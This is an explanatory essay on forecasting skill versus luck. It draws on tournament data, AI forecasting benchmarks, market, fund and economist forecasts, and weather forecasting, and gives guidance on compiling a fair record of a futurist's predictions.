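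In 2018, though, the best single predictor of later performance was at first the number of forecasts a person had made, which mostly reflected effort. Past accuracy overtook it once about 40 questions had resolved. Among the paid workers, who all had to make at least five forecasts a session, past accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

After 80 questions in 2018, models that combined past performance with personal traits explained between 34% and 57% of the differences between forecasters on the remaining questions, depending on how the researchers measured past accuracy. A simple average, adjusted for the difficulty of each question, gave 34%. Also adjusting for how close to the deadline each forecast was made raised this to 41%. The 57% came from item response theory, a method from educational testing that also gives more weight to the questions that best separate strong forecasters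 from weak ones. In 2019 the same method explained only 35% after 80 questions, though it explained 53% after 200.

Personal traits had only modest predictive value in the Good Judgment Project too. In Mellers and colleagues' data, the most predictive intelligence test had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, and the two political knowledge tests had correlations of 0.18 and 0.20. Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs was a worse predictor, as self-described foxes were not significantly more accurate than self-described hedgehogs. The measure relied crudely on self-description, and nearly everyone in the project was a keen amateur rather than a pundit with a theory to defend. Still, the label's failure to predict accuracy in a larger group is a reason for caution about choosing a forecaster for sounding like a fox.

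### What else could keep the same people on top

A reliability of 0.74 is far too high to come from luck alone, but forecasters can stay on top for reasons other than good judgment. The data on solo forecasters rule out only some of these reasons.

Elite teams cannot explain the result, because the 515 forecasters worked without seeing anyone else's forecasts, and the data include future superforecasters only for the seasons before their promotion. Training can explain very little of it. About half of the group had received roughly an hour of training, which would have helped them in both halves. But in Mellers and colleagues' data, the correlation between training and accuracy was 0.17, and an advantage of that size adds only about 0.03 (0.17 × 0.17) to the correlation between two halves.

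A forecaster could also look good by answering easy questions. To prevent this, the researchers standardised the scores by comparing each person only with others who answered the same question, so picking a question that everybody gets right doesn't help.

Standardising does not correct for people picking questions they know a lot about. The project encouraged this by telling volunteers to answer when they thought they knew more than the average forecaster. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, people who answered more questions tended to have slightly worse scores, which fits with the others being selective. A person who follows Turkish politics closely and answers only questions about Turkey could beat the other forecasters in both halves. That would be real skill, but it would not help with questions about Brazil that somebody else had chosen.

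Forecasting late can also give people an advantage, since most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. Somebody who always waits until the last week will look accurate in both halves. Atanasov and Himmelstein found a reliability of 0.68 for people's first forecasts on each question, but a first forecast can also be late. SAGE's figures are a better check because its researchers used item response theory to adjust for the time remaining. With the adjustment, the correlation between forecasters' accuracy on earlier and later questions was 0.30 in 2018 and 0.53 in 2019, compared with 0.36 and 0.54 without it. Timing therefore explains only a little of the persistence.

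Effort is harder to separate from ability. People differ greatly in how often they revise their forecasts, and each person's rate hardly changes. Atanasov and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.98 for the frequency of updating, higher than for accuracy. The more accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by about 11 percentage points at a time, while solo forecasters averaged 2.0 forecasts and changed them by about 20 points.

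Frequent updating cannot be the whole explanation, because the persistence in accuracy already appeared in people's first forecasts, before any revisions. Frequent updaters were no more accurate than others on their first forecast but much more accurate on their last. People who made small revisions were already more accurate at the start, presumably because a good first forecast needs less correcting. Past accuracy also still predicted later accuracy after Atanasov and colleagues controlled for all these habits. Effort on the first forecast could still be part of the explanation, however. Mellers and colleagues found that people who spent longer on a question before answering were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.30.

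For the dartboard critique, it does not matter much whether a good record comes from talent or diligence, because both last, unlike luck. It matters more to someone who relies on the forecaster, because a forecaster can stop being diligent. A person who earned a good record by checking the news every day may do much worse after taking a demanding job.

A random split can't rule out one kind of luck. Both halves of a person's questions come from the same few years, so a habit that happened to suit those years would help in both. In a quiet period, someone who always expects the status quo to continue will do well in both halves. Splitting by date, as SAGE did, is a stronger test because the later events hadn't happened yet, but each half covered only a few months. The season-to-season correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 are reassuring on this point, although they are lower.

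It is less clear how far skill carries over from one subject to another. Mellers and colleagues sorted the tournament's questions by region, length and format, and found that people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. But all the questions were about world affairs over the following months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, which the institute collected from 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. Either the superforecasters' skill carried over less well to these subjects, or specialists are harder to beat than ordinary volunteers. In either case, being a superforecaster is not a reason to prefer someone to a specialist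 on the specialist's own subject.

### What the better forecasters do differently

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used the tournament's data to work out where superforecasters' advantage comes from. Their model has three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much of what the forecaster relies on is relevant to the outcome. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. It is a fault in the forecaster's judgment, which makes it different from luck in how events turn out.

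The paper explains the three parts with two tosses of a fair coin, where forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more should always say 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.188. One who sees the first toss can say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this information improves the score to 0.125. A biased forecaster who also sees the first toss, but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, says 0% or 60% and scores 0.130. A noisy forecaster mistakes a toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss, says 0% or 50%, and scores 0.250, which is worse than always saying 25%.

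To apply this to real questions, the model treats an event as the result of many signals that add up to a total, Z*. The event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster sees only some of these signals, along with some irrelevant ones, and arrives at a different total, Z. Bias is the difference between the averages of Z and Z*. Information is their covariance, a measure of how closely they rise and fall together. Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance.

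Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and looked at forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. They arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. The table compares forecasts on the same 140 questions by superforecasters and by untrained people who worked alone.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
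| Bias (0 is best) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (1 is complete) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise (0 is best) | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The untrained forecasters overestimated the probability of change, as Tetlock's experts had. The superforecasters had little bias, nearly twice as much information and about a quarter of the noise. Each part's contribution depends on the other two, so the researchers calculated it with the improvements made in every possible order and took the average. Lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for about a third and better information for about a sixth.

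Most of the superforecasters' advantage came from making fewer erratic judgments rather than from noticing clues that others miss, which is the popular explanation. Among people working alone, nearly all the benefit of training also came from reducing this noise, although the project had designed the training to correct biases such as overconfidence and neglect of past frequencies.

The division warrants some caution. Noise is whatever the model leaves unexplained, so it may include systematic mistakes that the model does not capture. The superforecasters were also selected for consistently good scores, which noisy forecasters rarely achieve, and they were working in elite teams by the time of this comparison. The figures therefore reflect the combined effects of selection and teamwork.

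The same data can be used to compare the forecasters with a harder baseline than equal probabilities. The status quo changed in about one question in five, so always saying "no change" with certainty would have scored about 0.20. Always giving change a 20% chance would have scored about 0.16, although nobody could have known the right frequency in advance. Untrained individuals, at 0.19, did about as well as the first rule and worse than the second. Teams of trained forecasters, at 0.14, did slightly better than both rules, and only the superforecasters did much better. So the critique's mildest version, that the average forecaster is no better than chance, is wrong if chance means equal probabilities, but it is nearly right about untrained people if the baseline is "no change".

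### AI forecasters as a further check

AI systems provide another test of the claim that nobody can beat chance. They can answer hundreds of questions at little cost, and their makers enter them before anyone knows the outcomes. The main public test, ForecastBench, compares them with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, while a computer generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. According to the research group Epoch AI, scores run from 0% to 100%, and an uninformed guess earns 50%. A blog post by the company Lightning Rod, *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, put the superforecasters' median forecast first with 69.3% and several AI systems just behind it.

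In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably caught up. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by luck about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These gaps are too small to show that the superforecasters were better, but the results don't establish that the two sides were equal either.

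Cassi's system had also overtaken the superforecasters on questions from markets and forecasting platforms, which more often require judgment about one-off events. The superforecasters had previously led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project.

The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison with guessing. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the AIs, so the organisers have to adjust for difficulty. They acknowledge that this adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The number of AI entries also raises the superchimp problem. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, pointed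 out that with enough attempts "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark also favours humans, because it compares a single AI with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models. Humans were still ahead in other comparisons, such as the FutureEval contests, where *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals led individual bots.

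None of these doubts supports the claim that nobody beats chance, since both the superforecasters and the best AI systems scored far above 50%. The market price is a harder baseline. ForecastBench gives each entrant the current price on the market questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone had improved on it. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had scored worse than the price. With 527 forecasters, the usual 5% test would produce about 26 winners by luck alone. After Dominus allowed for this, no forecaster had beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

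## Where short-term forecasts are close to random and where they are not

Market prices are hard to beat, as the entrants on ForecastBench found, because anyone who can see that a price is wrong has a reason to trade on it, and the trading moves the price. Suppose a drug company's shares will be worth $100 each if a trial succeeds and $20 if it fails, and informed investors put the chance of success at 50%. Ignoring interest and risk, the shares should trade at about $60. If a new study raises the chance to 75%, buyers will push the price to about $80, perhaps within minutes. Reading the study the next day won't help anyone beat the new price, because it has a 75% chance of rising by $20 and a 25% chance of falling by $60, which is an average change of zero.

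The efficient market hypothesis is the idea that prices already reflect public information. If it is right, only news moves prices, and nobody can know the news in advance. The best simple forecast of next week's price is then very close to today's price, and a forecaster can add little to it. A broad share index does tend to rise slowly over the years, because investors demand a reward for taking risk, so someone who always predicts a rise will be right more often than not without any skill.

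### Stock market forecasters

In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1932), Alfred Cowles analysed the records of 45 professional agencies, some of which picked individual shares while others predicted the whole market. Sixteen financial services made about 7,500 share recommendations between January 1928 and July 1932, and these did 1.43% a year worse than the average share, according to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*. Even the best of these records looked more like luck than skill. The 24 publications that predicted the whole market did about 4% a year worse than random forecasts, The Irrelevant Investor reports.

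Cowles's 1944 follow-up study, reproduced in *Bibliographie financière*, extended the records of eleven market forecasters, seven of them to fifteen and a half years. Two readers independently graded how optimistic each forecast was. Cowles then calculated what an investor would have earned by putting everything into shares after a wholly optimistic forecast, half after a doubtful one and nothing after a wholly pessimistic one. He compared this with the return from always keeping half the money in shares.

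The eleven forecasters beat this baseline by an average of only 0.2% a year. The best beat it by 6.02% a year and the worst fell short by 5.62%. Cowles pointed out that the best of eleven attempts might look quite successful by chance. The forecasters were also far too optimistic. Of their 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 predicted a rise and only 1,085 a fall, although the market fell for more than half of the period and ended about a third lower. Cowles suggested that readers prefer good news, so a gloomy forecaster would struggle to stay in business.

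Cowles did find some evidence of skill in the most successful agency's record. Following its forecasts for forty years from 1903 would have earned 14.2% a year, compared with 10.9% for holding the shares in the Dow Jones index, and Cowles concluded that this success was "not entirely accidental". The years before 1928 are more convincing evidence, because Cowles had picked the agency for its results after that date. But an agency with a poor early record might not have survived until 1928, so even those years are biased in its favor.

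The agency followed trends, and Cowles found some support for doing so. Over a century, monthly share prices moved in the same direction as the month before 748 times and reversed direction 450 times. Coin tossing would almost never produce such a gap. But if each monthly figure is an average of prices during the month, that could explain some of the gap, because successive changes in averages tend to go the same way even when the underlying prices move at random. Cowles also admitted choosing the monthly interval with hindsight.

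Cowles may have been too harsh on some forecasters. Dimanid and Veloce, in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, recount the criticism that Cowles compared returns without adjusting for risk when he tested the forecasts of William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the Wall Street Journal. An investor who sometimes moves into cash takes less risk than one who always holds shares, so matching the market's return can be an achievement.

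More recent commentators have not done much better. *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, studied 6,627 US stock market forecasts by 68 commentators, which the research firm CXO Advisory had collected and marked as right or wrong. Most were short-term, with about two-thirds covering a month or less or giving no time frame. Only 48% were correct, even though the researchers counted neutral forecasts as correct. Always predicting a rise would probably have been correct more often.

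Bailey and colleagues also rescored the commentators, giving up to four times as much weight to long-term forecasts as to short-term ones and twice as much to specific forecasts as to vague ones. Scores then ranged from 17% to 79%. Bailey and colleagues concluded that some commentators had done very well, but most had scores that were not significantly different from chance.

The top score of 79% came from only seventeen forecasts, but some of the longer records are also very far from 50%. In CXO's simple count, one commentator was right on about 66% of 120 forecasts and another on about 29% of 132. Coin tosses would hardly ever produce either result, but a commentator's forecasts, unlike coin tosses, are usually not independent. Someone who says every week that shares will rise is repeating one opinion, and a long bull market will make nearly all of those forecasts correct. The same market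 will leave someone who keeps predicting a crash with a very poor record.

Market forecasts can also look impressive if the scorer uses an easy baseline. Bailey and colleagues mention an analysis of Wall Street strategists' predictions from 1999 to 2016, in which the average forecast had a correlation of 0.76 with the S&P 500's level at the end of the year. But this year's level is a good guide to next year's, so anyone who starts from the current price and adds a little will get a high correlation. The strategists failed to foresee the large changes, and in 2008 they overestimated the index by 64.3%.

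### Interest rates

*Trapped in the Here and Now* (Spiwoks, Gubaydullina and Hein, 2011) examined 158,022 forecasts made between 1989 and 2009 by banks, companies and research institutes. They predicted three-month interest rates and ten-year government bond yields in twelve countries, four or thirteen months ahead. The study grouped them into 1,182 series, each containing one institution's forecasts of one rate at one horizon.

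For each series, they calculated R², the square of the correlation, between the forecasts and the actual rate on the dates the forecasts were for. They then did the same with the rate on the dates the institution made the forecasts, and divided the first R² by the second. A ratio below 1 means that the forecasts followed the rate at the time they were made more closely than the rate they were meant to predict. The ratio was below 1 for 1,164 series, or 98.5%. For the average US forecast of the three-month rate thirteen months ahead, it was 0.46.

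Forecasters expected German bond yields to reach a low of 5.8% around the turn of 1994 and 1995, but yields peaked at 7.6%. A year later they expected a peak of 7.6%, and yields fell to a low of 5.9%. The forecasts followed almost the same path as the actual yields, about a year late.

Spiwoks and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including herd behaviour and a tendency to anchor on the current figure. But a ratio below 1 doesn't prove that the analysts were foolish, because an ideal forecaster would also get one if interest rates moved completely at random. The best possible forecast would then be today's rate, which matches the present perfectly and the future less well. The ratio ignores the size of the errors, so it can't show whether analysts did better or worse than a rule that always predicts "no change". It does show that their forecasts contained little information about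 the future beyond what was already in the current rate.

### Fund managers

A fund manager has to beat the market price repeatedly with real money, so fund returns are a tougher test of skill than published opinions. The average result, however, follows almost entirely from arithmetic. All investors together own the whole market. Passive investors, who hold a share of everything in it, earn the market return before costs, so active investors as a group must earn it too. If some of them beat the market, others must fall behind by the same amount. The average active investor would therefore fail to beat the market even if all of them were brilliant, so the critique's claim about the average forecaster does not show how much fund managers know.

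Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested whether any managers had skill by comparing 3,156 US share funds with simulated funds whose managers had none. They used monthly returns from January 1984 to September 2006. For each fund, they estimated alpha, the average return above or below that of a passive portfolio with similar exposure to the overall market, small companies and cheap shares.

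They then subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns. This left the ups and downs intact but made the fund's true alpha zero. They drew 273 months at random from the period, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again from those months, so any alpha that appeared was luck. They used the same months for all the funds, so that funds that tended to rise and fall together still did. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times.

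The table compares the t-statistics of the simulations with those of the real funds. A t-statistic is a fund's estimated alpha divided by the uncertainty in the estimate, which keeps a short or erratic record from looking better than it should. Only the top 2% of funds scored above the 98th percentile.

| Position among the funds | Simulation | Real funds, before fees | Real funds, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
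| 2nd percentile | −2.17 | −2.68 | −3.42 |
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −1.72 | −2.34 |
| Middle fund | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.62 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.01 |
| 98th percentile | 2.13 | 2.72 | 2.17 |

Before fees, the best funds did better and the worst did worse than would be expected from luck alone. Only about 3% of the simulations had a 98th percentile as high as the real one, and about 5% had a 2nd percentile as low. The evidence for skill at the top weakened when Fama and French also allowed for momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. About 9% of the simulations then reached the real 98th percentile.

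After fees, the bottom half of the table looks much worse, and the evidence of skill at the top nearly disappears. The comparison means something different here, because a fund with a true alpha of zero after fees has just enough skill to cover them. Most funds fell well short of that, and only the top few per cent did about as well as the simulation. Fama and French concluded that most, if not all, funds would do worse than passive investments after fees in the long run, including many with excellent past results.

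The differences in skill were also small. Fama and French estimated that the standard deviation of true alpha before fees was about 1.25% a year, so only about one manager in six added more than that. Differences this small take a very long time to detect. Suppose a manager adds 2% a year, but the fund's annual return typically strays from its benchmark by 6 percentage points in either direction. After nine years, the average return will still be uncertain by about 2 points (6 divided by the square root of 9), which is as much as the manager adds.

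For the same reason, a failure to find skilled managers is weak evidence that there are none. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, classified 75% of funds as having zero alpha after expenses, and found a significant share of skilled managers before 1996 but almost none by 2006. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested that method on simulated funds and found that it misclassified 65% of those with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% as having zero alpha. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, argue that Fama and French's method can also miss funds with large true alphas. Skilled managers may exist, but they are very hard to identify from their returns.

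### Economists

Nobody trades the unemployment rate directly, so economic forecasters don't have to beat a market price. *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2020) studied Bloomberg's surveys of forecasts for fourteen US figures, such as inflation, new jobs and home sales. The forecasts were made only seven to ten days before each official figure came out.

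They compared each firm with a simple statistical model that predicts a figure from its previous value, and with the average forecast of all the firms in the survey. The table shows how many firms did significantly better or worse than each of these baselines on five of the figures, before correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Figure | Firms | Better than the model | Better than the average forecast | Worse than the average forecast |
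|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 67 | 50 | 0 | 28 |
| Economic growth | 134 | 118 | 3 | 56 |
| New jobs | 153 | 97 | 4 | 58 |
| Unemployment rate | 149 | 52 | 1 | 63 |
| Building permits | 69 | 7 | 1 | 9 |

The economists clearly knew something that was not in the statistical model. Most firms beat it on most of the figures, often by a significant margin. But hardly any firm beat the average forecast, and many did significantly worse. For new jobs, 4 of the 153 firms looked better than the average. At the significance level the researchers used, about 8 would have done so by luck if every firm had been exactly as good as the average.

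The researchers then used a test that corrects for making many comparisons, in this case 1,001 between a firm and a baseline. Forty-nine firms still beat the statistical model on at least one figure, but only one firm beat the average forecast, and it had reported only during 2005. When the researchers required at least 25 forecasts, no firm beat the average.

This is partly because averaging cancels individual errors. For most of the figures, the firms' typical squared error was 10% to 30% larger than that of their average forecast, so a firm had to be noticeably better than its peers just to match it. Qu and colleagues also suggest that the firms use similar data and methods, in which case each would know little that the others don't. They recommend using the average forecast rather than following an individual economist, even one with a good record.

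A forecaster can be useful without having the best average accuracy. *Quantifying the Risk–Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) compares statistical and machine learning models with US professional forecasters. The models often had a lower average error, but few remained ahead once the comparison accounted for risk, because the professionals rarely made catastrophic mistakes. The paper suggests that this may reflect the value of human judgment about context.

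### People who called the big one

The public mostly hears about economists who predicted dramatic events that nobody else expected. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), by the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, argues that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. They used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters.

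NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that careful forecasters rarely make extreme predictions because extreme outcomes are rare. People who overreact to whatever they have just noticed make such predictions often. Suppose ten of fifty forecasters are reckless, and each of the ten predicts a surge in inflation in a quarter of all surveys, regardless of the evidence. The other forty are careful, and each has only a 5% chance of predicting a surge even when one is coming. When a surge arrives, on average two and a half reckless forecasters and two careful ones will have predicted it. The reckless are a fifth of the group but more than half of those who predicted the surge.

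Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, said that in the surveys the most accurate forecasters overall stayed closest to conventional wisdom, while people who had been spectacularly right once or twice were wrong more often than not. Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who correctly predicted high inflation when most expected it to be low. Sohn credited the forecast to a visit to a jeans manufacturer in California.

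The survey evidence is fairly thin. A hostile post on the blog Daily Speculations points out that the data covered only about three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The researchers counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. People who had more often made correspondingly extreme forecasts for such outcomes tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The post objects that anybody who makes many extreme forecasts will have a large average error. That is probably true, but it is also the reason not to trust a single dramatic success. The habit of making extreme forecasts also produces misses, which the public forgets.

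Despite this finding, someone who predicts something unusual may still have good judgment. Getting four out of five extreme predictions right is an outstanding record, but getting four out of fifty right is not, even though the number of successes is the same.

### Weather

Short-term weather forecasts are much better than random guesses. Forecasters usually predict tomorrow's highest temperature to within about two degrees Celsius, and they often give several days' warning of a major storm. Detailed forecasts are very good for the first few days and still useful at about a week, but by roughly two weeks they are little better than the average for the time of year. The range of useful forecasts has grown by about a day per decade.

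Weather forecasters have two simple baselines to beat: predicting the same weather as today and predicting what is usual for the season. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, always forecasting a 30% chance of rain gives a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a forecaster instead says 80% on three days in ten and 9% on the other seven, and it rains at about those rates. The score improves to about 0.11, or about half the error.

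Weather forecasters can do this because the atmosphere obeys known physical laws. They measure its current state with satellites, balloons and ground stations, and a computer calculates how that state will develop. Small measurement errors grow as the calculation runs further ahead, so forecasts eventually lose their accuracy. Weather also doesn't respond to forecasts, whereas share prices do. If everyone learns that a share price will rise on Thursday, people buy immediately and the price rises today.

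Although weather is predictable, the official forecast is hard to beat. If people could bet on tomorrow's rain at odds that already reflected that forecast, most would do no better than chance, even though rain is quite predictable. A forecaster can therefore look useless either because nobody can predict the event or because everybody already can. The second explanation applies to the gamblers, and Qu and colleagues' economists were in a similar position when they were compared with the group's average forecast.

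### What to ask before looking at the person

Before judging a forecaster's record, it helps to know how predictable the quantity is over the period being forecast. Skill is normal in forecasting tomorrow's rain, but even a very good record of forecasting next month's share prices is best treated as luck at first.

A forecaster's usefulness also depends on what forecasts already exist. If there is a market price, an official forecast or an average of many experts, a forecaster is worth listening to only if they improve on it. Where nobody has made a good public forecast, even modest knowledge can be valuable.

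The speed and clarity of feedback also matter. A weather forecaster gets hundreds of results a year and can notice within months that too many of the days given an 80% chance of rain stay dry. Someone who predicts the stock market's level at the end of each year gets ten results in a decade, too few to learn much from or for anyone else to judge. Day traders learn within hours whether they were right, but quick feedback cannot create skill where the price already reflects the available information.

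Political events a few months ahead are generally harder to predict than rain but easier than share prices. Many political questions have no well-informed market price to compete with, but a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat. The questions also take so long to resolve that a forecaster may need a year or more to build up a useful record.

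## How to assemble a fair record of someone's predictions

Tournament forecasters get a record automatically, because the organisers write the questions, set the deadlines and store every probability. Most people whose forecasts matter never enter a tournament. Their predictions are scattered across books, interviews and posts, and whoever collects and grades them makes choices that can substantially change the result. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but the programmer and blogger Dan Luu graded the list of predictions Diamandis had cited and put the accuracy at 7%.

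### Fix the rules before looking at outcomes

Before checking what happened, the collector should write down which period and sources to search, what counts as a prediction, and how to grade a partial success. Anyone who makes these decisions later will be tempted to drop an embarrassing miss as "not really a prediction". The collector should also list everything left out, with reasons. If the excluded items are mostly misses or mostly hits, the collector probably applied the rules selectively.

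Statements that something "may" or "could" happen are untestable, and Luu refused to score them. Other graders have been less strict. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports on a project in which the consultancy Arb Research graded the nonfiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Luu found that Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" a statement that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest".

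Vague wording is harder to spot when a forecast sounds bold. In 2005 Kurzweil said computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was wrong. A defender could say he meant computers would shrink into devices people carry around, but IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that such devices were already on sale in 2002. A good test of any lenient reading is therefore whether it was already true on the day of the prediction. If it was, the forecaster deserves no credit for it.

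When a prediction is still open, graders can state in advance what evidence would reverse their verdicts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, lists this evidence for each verdict.

### Collect every prediction from the period

Luu describes an easy way to become a famous futurist, which is to make 500 predictions, get 20 right, and talk only about those 20. The sign of this trick is a list of successes that doesn't include the total number of predictions made.

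Selection can also make forecasters look worse than they are. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had been settled and only one had come true. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over the same eighteen months and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. The two results are compatible because the ledger covers the boldest claims, and yes-or-no grading counts even a slightly late prediction as a miss.

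A complete collection is often impossible, so the collector should sample by a rule that doesn't depend on whether the predictions came true. Arb worked from 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Luu graded the predictions in a book by the physicist Michio Kaku from the first page to somewhere in the middle, and found 3% correct. The Kurzweil list was a weaker sample because Wikipedia's editors had chosen its entries. It left out a failed prediction that life expectancy would pass one hundred by 2019 and a correct one that a computer would beat the best human at chess by 2000.

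The collector must also decide what counts as a single prediction. In his 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like", Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the biggest AI models of 2023 would have half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train. This could count as one prediction or three. When Spicer used an AI model to extract the predictions from a single Asimov article in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, the count ranged from 6 to 17 across runs. Claims that would nearly always succeed or fail together should count as one.

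Repetition also inflates a record, as with commentators who say every week that shares will rise. A long record on very few subjects is a warning sign of this. A prediction repeated with the same deadline should count once, from the earliest date. If the forecaster moves the deadline, the revised version is a new prediction, and the old one stays on the record as a miss. For example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

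### Record the date, wording, deadline and probability

Each entry needs the exact words and enough of the surrounding passage to show what they meant. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel was much less than fifty years away. The passage was about elderly people retiring to the Moon, and Arb marked the prediction wrong. Out of context, it looks correct, since Sputnik flew eight years later.

Many predictions have no deadline, and those that haven't come true yet can't be graded unless the collector assigns one. Arb usually based it on the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. This is a reasonable guess, but the collector should mark such entries and check whether the result changes without them.

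The dates also show how many of the forecasts were made late, when the answer was nearly known. If a forecaster's good scores come mainly from the last days before each deadline, the collector can use one forecast per question from a fixed point, such as the first forecast or the one in effect thirty days before the deadline.

### Have other people grade the outcomes

Forecasters tend to grade themselves generously. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which used volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, called him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". One exception is the software engineer Steve Yegge, who thought that readers were scoring the predictions he made in 2004 too kindly. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9, or between 7 and 8 with credit for getting the general direction right.

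The best graders don't know whose predictions they are grading. The collector can remove the forecaster's name, mix in predictions by other people, and give the list to at least two graders who work separately. If the graders could recognize the forecaster from the writing style, they should at least have no stake in the result.

The collector should publish how much the graders disagreed. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong (2020) had volunteers grade 105 predictions from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The standard deviation of a prediction's grades would be 0 if everyone agreed and about 1.4 if the graders split evenly across all five grades. The average standard deviation was 0.97, even though the predicted events had already happened or failed to happen.

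Graders also make plain mistakes. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb's data listed this as correct until a reader, who thought it a complete miss, objected. Arb then changed it to ambiguous. Arb had offered to pay for each correction, a cheap safeguard that more graders could copy.

The credit given for partial hits often changes the final figure more than any of these errors does. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that includes predictions for the following year, graded its ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The hit rate is 20% if partial hits count as nothing, 45% if they count as half and 70% if they count in full. The table applies three rules to several records, including Arb's grades as reported in Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems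 ... Fine*.

| Record | Right | Partial or unclear | Wrong | Hit rate, partials wrong | Hit rate, partials left out | Hit rate, partials right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 14 | 29 | 35% | 44% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 48 | 148 | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 7 | 41 | 28% | 32% | 39% |
| State of AI Report, 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 61% | 66% |
| State of AI Report, 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 40% | 70% |

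Heinlein ranks last of the three writers under every rule, so that finding is fairly safe. Asimov and Clarke change places depending on the rule, so we can't say which was more accurate.

### Attach a baseline to each prediction

For every entry, the collector should write down what a well-informed person would have expected on the same date. Good sources for this baseline are a market price, a forecasting platform, an expert survey or the existing trend. A single baseline for the whole record is usually too crude. The State of AI Report says that a coin flip is the wrong comparison for its own forecasts because most of them concern unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing within a year.

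Where no other forecasts from the time survive, someone has to judge how surprising each prediction was. Arb used a scale from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to base it on. On the predictions rated 4 or 5, leaving out the unclear ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. Almost all of Heinlein's correct predictions were therefore easier ones, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

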